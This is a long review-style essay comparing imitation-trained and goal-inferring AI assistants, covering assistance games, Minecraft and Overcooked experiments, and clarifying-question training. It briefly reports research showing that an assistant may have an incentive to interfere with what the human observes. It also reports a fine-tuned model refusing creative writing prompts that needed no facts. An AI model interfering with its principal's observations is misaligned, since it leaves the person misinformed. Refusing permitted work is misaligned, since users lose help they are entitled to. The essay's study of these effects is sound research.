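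Other researchers have reduced the computation needed to plan ahead. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) makes the calculation exponentially smaller by using the fact that the human already knows everything relevant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient methods for a pair who play many times and learn as they go. Designers can also do most of the planning during training and store the results in a neural network, as Laidlaw and colleagues did. When exact planning takes too much computation, designers can approximate it, though whether an approximation is good enough depends on the task.

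### Goals that are not on the list

Bayes' rule can only move probability among goals the assistant has considered. A goal that starts with zero probability stays at zero, whatever the principal does. A robotic nurse that considers only two kinds of scissors will interpret every gesture as a request for one or the other, even when the surgeon wants a different instrument, such as a freer.

A designer can add a goal called "something else" to the assistant's list. If this goal starts with a probability of 5 per cent, and a particular gesture occurs 20 per cent of the time under it but only 1 per cent of the time under each known goal, one such gesture raises its probability to 51 per cent. This doesn't identify what the surgeon wants, but it shows that the known goals may not cover it, so the assistant should stop and ask. Designers can also build goals out of parts. In Laidlaw and colleagues'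 game, a goal is an arrangement of blocks, so there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals and nobody had to list them. It is harder to see what the parts of a tactful letter would be.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes an assistant that doesn't infer goals. It tries instead to increase the person's ability to control her surroundings, which should help her with whatever she wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the idea from one step ahead to many, partly because an inferred goal that is slightly wrong can lead an assistant to do serious harm. This is a sensible way to help someone whose goals are unknown, but a person with plenty of control over her surroundings may still have to search for what she needs, as a surgeon with 40 instruments within reach has to look for the scissors.

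### When the human model is wrong

Everything the assistant infers depends on its model of the human, and a bad model can make it confident and wrong. In the example of the two kinds of scissors, suppose the nurse assumes that surgeons reach for the thread 99 per cent of the time when they want stitch scissors and 1 per cent of the time when they want the other kind. But this surgeon reaches for the thread out of habit, whichever scissors he wants. When he does, the nurse becomes 98.5 per cent sure that he wants stitch scissors, sees no reason to ask, and passes them. The true probability is still 40 per cent, so she can expect to lose 0.2, when she would have gained 0.8 by asking. Turner made this kind of mistake about his head of department's silences, and each new silence made him surer.

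A common model of human behavior assumes that people usually choose what is best for them and sometimes slip. It fails badly with people who are still finding out what they like. Someone who orders a different dish on each of her first five visits to a restaurant is not showing a preference for the fifth. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), an assistant watches a simulated person choose between slot machines and then decides which to play. The assistant helped all four kinds of imperfect learner when it had a correct model of how they learn, but it could do worse than no assistant at all when it ignored that the person was learning. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, one of the researchers later worried that the setting might be too simple to be interesting, but still counted the need to model learning among the paper's main contributions.

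Assuming that people slip at random can also give an assistant a reason to withhold information. *Observation Interference* (2024) studies assistance games in which the person and the assistant may each see only part of the state. It proves that if the person makes errors of this kind, the assistant may have an incentive to interfere with what she observes, even though they share a goal.

Accurate models of people's mistakes would help, but we do not know exactly how people fall short of the best choice (Filan, 2020). An assistant can treat a person's biases as a second unknown and infer them together with the goal. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) does this with an assistant that gives advice and leaves the decision to the person. The assistant only has to reduce uncertainty that affects its advice. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, so the designer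 has to assume something about which biases are likely. Planning with better models also takes more computation. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* recalls that the slot machine problem was hard to solve because the assistant had to keep track of what the person believed as well as what she wanted.

### Where the human model comes from

Fern and colleagues first assumed that people are close to rational, then let the assistant revise that assumption as it watched them. Designers now also commonly train the human model by imitation. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded people building houses and used behaviour cloning to predict their next actions. The resulting models predicted real players much better than models that assumed the players were trying to build as efficiently as possible.

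A machine that plans therefore still relies on imitation, but it imitates the principal instead of the helper. For example, a surgeon's hand may slow before he asks for a finer instrument, and a human model cloned from recordings could learn this tacit habit even though nobody had described it. The assistant would then work out what to pass, even in combinations of circumstances that no nurse in the recordings had faced.

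The human model needs records that show the goal as well as the behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues had these because they gave each player a blueprint of the house to build. In an operating theatre, the recording usually shows a few seconds later whether the surgeon cut tissue or thread, and an engineer could use this to label the request. A recording of an employer who hopes her assistant will end a meeting for her would be much harder to label. The human model can also fail in the ways any clone can, for example if the cameras miss the thread the surgeon is glancing at.

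Some of the nurse's judgment belongs in the reward rather than in the human model. In the example of A and B, the penalty for asking a question was given as 0.2. In a real operating theatre, it depends on who is asking, how the operation is going and how many questions she has already asked, and Collins would count much of this as collective tacit knowledge. If the designer sets the penalty at 0.9 when it should be 0.2, the assistant will guess and get a reward of 0.2 instead of 0.8. If the designer sets it at 0.2 when it should be 0.9, the assistant will ask and get 0.1 instead of 0.2.

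## What happened when copying and planning assistants were tested on the same tasks?

Laidlaw and colleagues compared an assistant trained by imitation with one they built to plan while uncertain about the goal. Each helped people build houses in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. The planning assistant was far more useful, but it had also practiced much more.

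### Building someone else's house

The game takes place in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each either empty or filled with one of nine kinds of block. A player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. That makes more than 20,000 actions when every position and kind of block is counted separately, though usually only a few are possible at a given moment.

The human sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint laid over the game. The assistant sees the blocks and the human's actions but not the blueprint, and the two players can't talk. The designs come from a collection of houses that people had built as they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues kept some of these houses out of training and tested the assistants only on those.

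Both players earn a point when either brings the building one step closer to the blueprint, and lose a point when either takes it one step further away. If the assistant is 80 per cent sure that a position should hold a stone block rather than be empty, placing the stone earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. If it is only 10 per cent sure, placing the stone loses 0.8 points on average, so it should leave the position alone until the human's work provides more evidence.

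### Looking ahead without the blueprint

The planning assistant, AssistanceZero, is an extension of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go and chess better than any person. A chess program can look ahead because it knows the rules and what counts as winning. The building assistant does not know which blocks the human wants or what she will do next, so its neural network learns to predict both. From the history of the game so far, the network produces four outputs:

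- a probability for each action the assistant might take
- an estimate of the reward still to come
- for every position in the grid, a probability for each kind of block the finished house might have there
- a probability for each action the human might take

The assistant uses these outputs in a tree search, which tries out possible futures before each move. The search picks an action for the assistant, draws an action for the human from the network's predictions, works out the resulting arrangement of blocks, and estimates the reward from the predicted house. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it has not yet explored, where the network estimates how much reward would follow. The search then adds this result to its running average for every action that led there.

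At each point the search explores the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(h,a)+c\,\pi(a\mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1+N(h,a)}$$

Here $h$ is the history, $Q$ is the average result of the action so far, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $\pi$ is the network's probability for it. The constant $c$, which Laidlaw and colleagues set to 1, controls how much the search explores. Suppose the search has made 16 tries. One action has an average of 0.6 from nine tries and a probability of 0.5, so it scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 4/10 = 0.8. Another has an average of 0.4 from one try and a probability of 0.3, so it scores 0.4 + 0.3 × 4/2 = 1.0. The search tries the second action next, despite its lower average. Actions that keep doing well collect the most tries, and the assistant favours those when it moves.

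The network starts out knowing nothing, and improves through a loop:

1. The assistant plays 256 games at once with a simulated human, and chooses every action by search.
2. After 64 steps of each game, the program stores what happened, together with the search's choices and the true blueprints.
3. Training adjusts the network's action probabilities towards the search's choices. It adjusts the other three outputs towards the reward that followed, the true blueprint and the human's actual actions.
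4. The assistant carries on playing with the improved network.

Laidlaw and colleagues ran this loop 500 times. They discouraged sudden changes in the network's predictions of the house, because the network tended to fit the latest houses too closely. Without this, the assistant's share of the building fell from 25 to 18 per cent.

### A partner to practise with

The training loop runs for about 8.2 million steps, too many for real people to play, so the assistant practised with a model of a human player. To make this model, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half of the sessions the builder worked alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped.

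The experiments used three kinds of human model. One learned to build from reward alone, one learned to imitate the recorded builders, and one combined that imitator with a search that had access to the blueprint. The table's middle column gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model assigned to a real player's next action when building alone.

| Human model | Probability of the real player's action | House completed after 10 minutes |
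|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.0005% | 99% |
| Clone | 15% | 41% |
| Clone with search | 14% | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The model trained on reward built much faster than people and was useless for predicting them. The clone predicted people best but built at about half their speed, probably because its small errors compounded. Adding search to the clone brought its speed close to real players' and reduced its accuracy only slightly. Laidlaw and colleagues used this combined model to train their final assistant. The assistants they trained with reward-only models did worst when paired with other human models.

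### The imitation assistant

The rival assistant learned in two stages, much as chatbots do. In the first, called pretraining, the cloned human model built 10,000 houses with the blueprint in view. Laidlaw and colleagues then removed the blueprints from the records and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. The trained network works like the autocomplete in a programmer's editor, which fills in the next piece when it can predict with high confidence what the person will do.

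The second stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the nine sessions with a human helper. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings and kept the one whose assistant built most of the house. They then paired each assistant with the combined human model:

| Assistant | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
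| Pretrained only | 240 | 2.3% |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the human about a quarter of her actions. The fine-tuned assistant saved her four, which is within the margin of error.

AssistanceZero had an advantage in this test because it had trained with the same human model. A fairer test used real people. Sixteen participants each built one house five times, once for practice and then in random order under four conditions: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. Nobody told them which helper they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

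Participants particularly liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one game it built the walls too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the rest.

### Why the copy helped so little

Nine sessions are very few demonstrations for a task with so many possible houses. AssistanceZero trained for the equivalent of 5,000 full games. The experiment can't rule out that an assistant that had copied thousands of sessions with a skilled helper would have done much better.

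The human helper in the fine-tuning recordings could not see the blueprint and had to work out the goal from the same evidence the copy would have, so hidden information in those recordings does not explain why fine-tuning failed. But the pretraining records came from a simulated builder who did see the blueprint. A network that predicts this builder without the blueprint has the same problem as the clone in Poisoned Doors, because its best prediction is an average over all the houses that fit what it has seen. Fine-tuning had to turn this network into a helper using only nine examples.

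Practice and reward alone did not guarantee a helpful assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained assistants with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning method. They paired each one with a cloned human model that needed 200 actions when building alone. The basic PPO assistant did not reduce that number. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best version practised for nearly 5 million steps, earned reward only for its own blocks and had extra training in choosing the right kind of block. It built 7 per cent of the house and cut the human model's actions to 191. With the same partner, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent and cut them to 158.

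PPO did no better when Laidlaw and colleagues also trained its network to predict the house. Predicting the goal seems to help only when the assistant uses the prediction to compare possible actions, as AssistanceZero's search does.

The experiment also leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which most chatbot developers use after fine-tuning. In RLHF, people judge the assistant's answers, and their judgements supply the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues thought it would be hard to apply here because more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and a judge could hardly tell whether a single step to the left was more helpful than a step up.

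The result shows that the same recordings can be more useful as evidence about the person being helped than as examples of helping, but not that imitation in general is a poor way to learn to help. AssistanceZero's human model also came from those 18 sessions, and it was good enough to train an assistant that real people found useful. But the planner also had a rule for scoring every block, as well as thousands of blueprints to check its guesses against, and few real tasks provide either.

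### A copy that worked

One test by Laidlaw and colleagues supports imitation. After training, they turned off the search and let the network choose actions directly. The human model still needed 158 actions, and the assistant still built 27 per cent of the house.

The network could do without the search because it had been learning to copy it. For each history $h$ that came up in practice, training made the following quantity as small as possible:

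$$-\sum_a \pi_{\text{search}}(a\mid h)\,\log\pi_\phi(a\mid h)$$

This is the loss used in behaviour cloning, with the search as the demonstrator.

The search was an unusually good demonstrator. It chose actions using only what the network could observe. It also supplied an action for every situation the assistant got into, including those that followed the assistant's own mistakes, as the expert does in DAgger. It could supply millions of these actions, each suited to the network's current estimate of the house.

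The copy also needed to remember what the human had done earlier in the game. In a separate test, an assistant without memory between steps gave no useful help, while the normal version built a quarter of the house.

This is good evidence that a policy can stay responsive without planning when it acts. The evidence would be stronger if a fresh network had learned equally well from recordings of the finished assistant, because the network in this test also learned to predict the house and the human's actions. We also don't know how well the copy would perform if the scoring changed, for example if the penalty for a wrong block were 10 points instead of 1. Unlike the search, the copy could not recalculate how cautious to be.

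### Working with a partner

Micah Carroll, who played the expert helper in the Minecraft study, had led an earlier comparison using the cooking game Overcooked, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019). In the game, two cooks share a kitchen and serve as many soups as they can. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for it to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both cooks know the goal, so the hard part is working together.

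Carroll and colleagues recorded between 12 and 17 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They split each set of recordings in half and cloned a player from each half. One clone served as a training partner, and the other stood in for a human in the tests. They compared three main kinds of agent:

- agents that had practised only with other AI agents
- the training clone itself, playing as a cook
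- an agent that had learned by reinforcement learning with the training clone as its partner

The agents trained with other AI agents did very well with each other but much worse with the simulated human. With that partner, the clone usually did at least as well as they did, and the agent that had practised with the clone did best. Imitation therefore produced a reasonable cook, but it was more useful for modelling the human partner when training another agent.

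In one kitchen, the cooks have to walk round a ring. Agents that had practised only with one another acted as if everyone would go the same way round, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The agent that had practised with the clone usually adapted to the human's route when it was carrying onions, but took the shorter way regardless when it was fetching soup.

Sixty people then played with one agent each. The agent trained with the clone scored significantly higher overall than those trained with other AI agents, though by less than in simulation. It was clearly better in three kitchens and about as good as the best of the others in two. Carroll and colleagues did not have people play with the clone, so there is no direct comparison of the two with human partners. They argued, plausibly, that their agent would probably have scored higher, because in some kitchens the agent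 and a human scored higher than two humans did, and a copy can rarely do better than the people it copies.

In the two kitchens where planning was practical, a planner did well if it had the exact model of its partner, but got stuck in loops if it used the training clone as its model instead. To keep the calculation manageable, the planner assumed that its partner would always do the same thing in the same situation, so even a small difference between the two clones could leave it waiting for something that never happened. An assistant trained by reinforcement learning with the same imperfect clone did much better.

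*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) uses a later version of the game that adds tomatoes, and describes a person who dislikes onions. Tomato soup takes more moves, so the AI partners in the training group had all learned to make only onion soup. An agent that had practised with this group had never played with a partner that had a different preference, and it spoiled the person's tomato soup.

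### Helping before the goal is clear

*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) tested helpers in a simulated home, where the person might be setting a table, loading a dishwasher or stocking a fridge. The five kinds of task had 661 possible goals in total. A neural network trained on 6,000 recordings of a simulated person working alone proposed 20 goals at a time. For each goal, the helper predicted what the person it was helping would do next, and it discarded the goals that did not fit her actions.

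The helper then chose an action that would be useful for many of the remaining goals. If the person had picked up two forks but might be heading for either of two tables, the helper handed her the plates instead of guessing where to put them. When it found that it had fetched one fork too many, it put the extra fork back.

In 100 test episodes set in unfamiliar apartments, this helper saved more time than one that always planned for the most probable goal. It also beat a helper that chose steps useful for randomly picked goals, an idea Puig and colleagues took from work on increasing a person's control over their surroundings. A helper that knew the goal from the start set the upper limit, finishing tasks 2.29 times as fast as the person could alone. In 40 later trials with ten people, the three helpers tested ranked in the same order as in simulation.

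None of these rival assistants imitated a human helper, so the study compares ways of planning. Its main lesson is that an assistant should account for its uncertainty when choosing what to do, instead of acting on its best guess. *MindZero* (2026) describes the same problem in another building game, where a helper can save little time if it waits too long and may have to undo its work if it commits too early.

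An assistant can also use what a person says to narrow down her goal. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) designed an assistant called CLIPS in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. They used a puzzle in which a person wants one of four gems behind locked doors. She walks a few steps and then says something like "Can you pass me the red key?", although there may be three red keys. For each gem, CLIPS works out a plan for the person and itself, then uses a language model to estimate how likely someone with that plan would be to say those words.

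The table gives results for 30 of these puzzles, including judgements from 100 people who saw the same evidence.

| Method | Probability given to the right gem | Chosen help that was correct |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS, using actions and words | 74% | 97% |
| Words only | 55% | 90% |
| Actions only | 31% | 43% |
| Following the words literally | – | 65% |
| GPT-4V | 29% | 39% |
| People | 67% | 83% |

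CLIPS passes something close to the scissors test, because which red key it should fetch depends on where the person is going. In one puzzle, the person asks for one red key but needs two, and CLIPS fetches both. In a simulated home, a person puts out three plates and asks for the forks and knives, and the assistant has to work out that she needs three of each.

CLIPS also avoids mistaking its own actions for evidence about the person's goal. An assistant that made this mistake might infer from not having moved yet that the goal required no help.

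These results are limited because the person in the puzzles was simulated, there were few goals to choose between, and CLIPS could not ask questions. GPT-4V barely beat random guessing among the four gems, but it is a 2023 model and a poor guide to what current models can do. It also had no special training for the task, so its score is not a fair test of imitation.

Imitation and inference can also work together in one machine. *Assistron* (2026) describes a robot built on an off-the-shelf model that turns images and instructions into movements. Such models usually learn from recorded demonstrations. Assistron adds a step that infers what the user wants from spoken commands and joystick movements. Users had to rearrange objects to match a picture the robot could not see, for example by putting a marker pen in a red cup. With Assistron, they spent half as long actively using the joystick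 as when they controlled the robot directly.

### From blocks to conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested how to apply the same approach to language models. The assistant's messages would be its actions, and the hidden goal would be a written task description. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes training of this kind. The training removes details from a full image description and rewards the assistant for recovering them from a simulated user who may run out of patience.

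The choice of simulated user matters as much as the choice of human model did in Minecraft. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant by reinforcement learning and changed only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model prompted to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

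In a study with 283 participants, people preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained original 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with a model that imitates real users 58 per cent of the time. In a separate test, a larger imitation model produced a better assistant, but a larger role-playing model did not. The imitation model's advantage was greatest in creative writing, where success depends on what the user wants, and was not statistically significant in mathematics and coding.

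Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, compared planning with a form of copying in language. Their assistant, REVOIR, uses a language model to list what the user might mean and how likely each meaning is. It then simulates asking a question, receiving various answers and acting on them. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the trouble to the user.

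The researchers tested REVOIR on cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. They compared it with a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions so that it could better match a teacher who knew the preferences. The fine-tuned model satisfied 44 per cent of preferences. REVOIR satisfied between 56 and 59 per cent when its instructions included examples of other users' preferences, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. Without those examples, it satisfied about 50 per cent.

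In a question-answering task, some simulated users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, which made it less important to ask first. REVOIR adapted by asking these users fewer questions, while the other methods asked more.

However, the planner had some advantage in the cooking tasks because it chose its actions using the same measure that decided its final score, although it had to guess the preferences. It looks only one question ahead, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested it with real users. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) extends assistance games to goals that emerge in conversation, so the designer does not have to list them beforehand.

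A language model can do much worse than people at working out what a user wants, whether it plans or imitates. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) had 14 models talk with simulated users who made vague requests, then pick the intended task from 15 candidates. On average, the models picked correctly 22 to 32 per cent of the time, depending on the type of task, compared with 48 per cent for people. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each improved a small model, but it still did worse than people.

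Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied games that a human and an assistant play together repeatedly. They proved that their learning method eventually scores at least about 63 per cent of what the best pair of policies would score, and that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share in every such game. The guarantee covers the worst case, so an assistant may do much better on houses or recipes, where one part of the goal gives clues to the rest.

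## Do language models trained on example answers learn when to ask?

Most chatbots begin their training as assistants by copying example answers. Their users, like the surgeon who says "Scissors please", often leave out details the assistant needs to help them well. A teacher who asks for a maths lesson plan may not mention that it has to include a quiz. The assistant can guess or ask, and a good one asks only when the reply is likely to be worth the interruption. Clarifying questions are therefore a useful test of whether an assistant trained by imitation responds to what its user needs.

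### What the examples change

A pretrained language model continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, because many documents contain lists of them. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) note in *RLSR* that such models often repeat themselves or extend the prompt instead of following it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by applying the loss from behaviour cloning to each word or part of a word in the example answers.

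During SFT the model predicts each word from the earlier words of the example, but in use it has to continue from its own words. Wang, Wong and Belkin used the same example answers for reinforcement learning (RL). Their model wrote eight answers to each prompt and was rewarded for those closest in meaning to the human one. On a test of open-ended instructions, a model with 7 billion parameters won 21 per cent of comparisons after SFT, 26 per cent after RL, and 31 per cent after both. Copying good answers can also make a model worse at things it could already do. In another of their experiments, SFT cut a Llama model's score on a hard test of knowledge and reasoning from 33 to 23 per cent, while RL left it almost unchanged.

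### Style or ability?

*LIMA* (2023) fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 varied prompts, with answers all in the style of a helpful assistant. According to an expert's summary in *OpenScholar* (2024), people judged the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases. *LIMA* proposed the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with people.

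*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), published in the same month, examined open models trained to imitate the answers of stronger commercial ones. The imitating models improved in style and followed instructions better, but they remained well behind in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving, a gap that paid raters had trouble noticing.

The two results are compatible. If the pretrained model can already do what the examples show, a thousand examples may be enough to bring out that ability. If it can't, it picks up the tone of a capable assistant, and people who judge the model by its tone will overrate it. *The False Promise* concludes that a group with an equally good pretrained model could easily copy another group's assistant. Neither result measures how much of good help is format. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025)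 makes this objection to the studies that followed LIMA, because those studies showed only that shallow changes can produce some of the improvement.

Later work suggests that the choice of examples matters a great deal. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on one fixed set of instructions kept following the old meaning when the instructions changed. For example, a model trained only on card puzzles in which a king counts as ten might still count it as ten after being told it is worth 13. Lin and colleagues largely removed this failure of responsiveness by varying the instructions in the training examples. When they also included worked reasoning in the examples, SFT matched or beat RL on their tests.

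Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found another reason why comparisons often favour RL. RL tries each problem many times, so it usually learns from many more correct solutions than SFT does. When they matched the total number of attempts, SFT generalised as well as RL, and when they also mixed solutions from several sources, it did better. Both studies used problems whose answers a program can check, so the researchers could tell which solutions were worth copying. Judging whether an assistant should have asked a question is much harder.

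### Facts the model does not have

One training question in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) asks what year the photographer Herman Leonard opened his own studio in Greenwich Village. Suppose a model is trained to copy the answer, 1948. If it saw the date in pretraining, it learns to state a fact it can recall. If it didn't, the main thing it can learn is to answer this kind of question with a confident year. The date is then hidden information, because the writer of the example had it and the model doesn't.

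Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, measured how common this is. They took 3,468 prompts with answers written by volunteers, broke the answers into single claims, and tested whether the pretrained model could recall each claim when asked about it in five different ways. The model could not reliably recall about a fifth of the claims that required knowledge. The researchers then had another model remove the unfamiliar claims, or replace the whole answer with a refusal if too little was left.

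A small model trained on the original answers was asked to write biographies of 500 people, and 36 per cent of its claims were correct. A second model, trained on the trimmed answers, got 56 per cent right, but it declined to write 252 of the biographies, compared with 4 for the first, and made half as many correct claims in total. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of following instructions, mostly creative writing tasks that needed no facts.

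To check the cause, Becker and colleagues built three training sets with the same prompts and the same number of refusals, and varied only the share of familiar claims. The model trained only on familiar claims got 52 per cent of its biographical claims right and declined to write 214 biographies. With half the claims familiar, the figures were 39.5 per cent and 13, and with none familiar they were 39.1 per cent and 4. Making half the claims unfamiliar therefore lowered accuracy about as much as making all of them unfamiliar. The likely reason for these results is that a model can learn to refuse when it can't recall something only if its other examples don't show it stating things it can't recall. However, the answers in the three sets differed somewhat in length, which may explain part of the result.

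Another explanation, from *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), is that learning unfamiliar facts makes a model forget familiar ones. Both effects may occur, and removing unfamiliar claims from the examples should reduce either one.

Reflection, an AI company, filters its examples for this reason. It removes those in which a model guessed at live data, or at the result of a tool it didn't have, instead of saying that it lacked them. It also trains the model on examples of declining to answer. An expert could not simply write these, because the model doesn't have the same gaps in knowledge as the expert. Reflection therefore had an earlier version of the model attempt each question 16 times at each of several levels of effort. It kept refusals only from questions that the model never answered correctly and refused in most attempts, and correct answers only from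 questions that the model never answered incorrectly.

RL then taught the model how sure it had to be before answering, without teaching it new facts. A correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, so answering had a higher expected score than refusing only if the model was more than 50 per cent likely to be right. Before this training, when the model reasoned for longer, it gave wrong answers to 41 per cent of the questions it had declined after brief reasoning. After the training, it did so for 12 per cent.

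### Asking for what the user left out

A user can supply missing information if the assistant asks for it. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with writing tasks from a collection that 266 professionals in 25 fields helped create. The assistant saw the aim of each task and the relevant facts, but not the recommended procedure or the required contents of the document. In a task to plan a maths lesson for six- and seven-year-olds, for example, the hidden part called for quizzes during the lesson and activities for pupils of different abilities.

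The assistant could ask up to five questions of a simulated user, a language model that had the hidden text. GPT-4o then wrote the document from the conversation, regardless of which model had asked the questions. Another language model checked the document against a list of requirements, and the score was the share of requirements met.

| Model asking the questions | Training for the task | Average score |
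|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | SFT on synthetic conversations | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | Questions from real meetings | 0.57 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | SFT on synthetic conversations | 0.46 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | RL | 0.65 |

SFT made both models slightly worse. Huang and colleagues conclude that it does not reliably teach a model to ask good questions in new situations, but their examples were a poor test of imitation. They had no recordings of people asking such questions, so they showed a language model the whole task, including the hidden part, and had it write a conversation in which an assistant uncovers that part. The model therefore wrote the assistant's questions with the hidden information already in view. A model trained on these conversations, without that information, can learn how such questions are worded but not how to work out which ones to ask.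 In the maths task, GPT-4o after SFT asked whether the teacher had any specific learning outcomes in mind, a question that would suit almost any lesson.

The results also varied by field. SFT raised GPT-4o's score from 0.56 to 0.62 in the social sciences and lowered it from 0.50 to 0.36 in technology. SFT would be unlikely to have both effects if it simply failed to teach questioning, though the study does not show how many tasks came from each field.

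The RL model earned a point for every question whose answer drew on at least one hidden sentence. It did well by the study's own measure, and three human judges preferred its questions to those of o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model, 62 per cent of the time and preferred o3-mini's 20 per cent of the time. But it also asked the teacher how to make a lesson plan that adapts to pupils' engagement during the class. The simulated user could answer because its hidden text contained the procedure. A real teacher might reply that this was what she wanted help with. Every task had something missing and there was no penalty for asking, so the study tested what to ask but not whether to ask at all.

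### Noticing a missing number

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking*, included some problems where the right decision was not to ask. They made the others by removing one key number from school maths problems. In one, Axel has 50 silver pesos, Anna has twice as many silver pesos and 40 more gold ones, and the task is to find how many pesos they have together. A hasty solver adds 50, 100 and 40. But the 40 is how many more gold pesos Anna has than Axel, and his number has been removed. It was 80, so the right total is 350.

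Each model's instructions were to answer if it could and otherwise ask for what it needed. A simulated user who had the original problem replied, and the model then gave its answer. The table shows how often two small models solved the incomplete problems, and how often they asked a needless question about complete ones.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B: incomplete problems solved | Qwen3-1.7B: needless questions | Llama-3.2-3B: incomplete problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B: needless questions |
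|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| SFT | 39% | 7% | 32% | 31% |
| RL | 61% | 8% | 58% | 8% |
| SFT, then RL | 74% | 7% | 74% | 13% |

Here SFT did teach models to ask. Qwen learned to ask at mostly the right times: it asked about 78 per cent of the incomplete problems and only 7 per cent of the complete ones. Llama learned the habit of asking much better than the judgment of when to ask. It asked about nearly a third of the complete problems, and its accuracy on them fell from 64 to 49 per cent.

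These examples were also synthetic, and the model that wrote the questions again had an advantage, because the researchers told it that each problem lacked information. But the model trained on the examples could discover this by reading the problem carefully. In Huang and colleagues' tasks, the text the assistant saw gave few clues about what the hidden part contained. This difference probably explains much of why SFT helped in one study and not the other, although the tasks differ in many other ways.

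RL trained models more directly on when to ask. It gave 1 point for a correct final answer, added half a point for asking about an incomplete problem, and took away half a point for asking about a complete one. Its advantage over SFT grew on less familiar problems. In a small test, Wang and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter model harder competition problems with a premise removed, and let it reason before replying. The model solved 17 per cent without training, 27 per cent after SFT and 60 per cent after RL.

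Reasoning at length helped only after the model had been trained with reinforcement learning. Before that training, it lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the school problems from 56 to 45 per cent, because untrained models tended to speculate about the missing number until they settled on an answer. After training, it raised the score from 82 to 86 per cent.

### What a question is worth

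The loss in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) doesn't depend on how much harm a mistake does. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that learns to work out which of several objects a customer means by copying the decisions of an ideal questioner. In its training, asking an unnecessary question counts as much as choosing the wrong object.

A training method can instead score the questions a model asks. Li, Wu and Meng found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) that models given only written instructions either asked about every query or asked vague questions. Their method has separate rewards for deciding whether to ask and for choosing the question. It scores a question by how much the user's reply raises the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. If the reply raises this probability from 20 to 80 per cent, the question scores log 4, or about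 1.4. If the reply leaves the probability unchanged, the question gets a score of zero.

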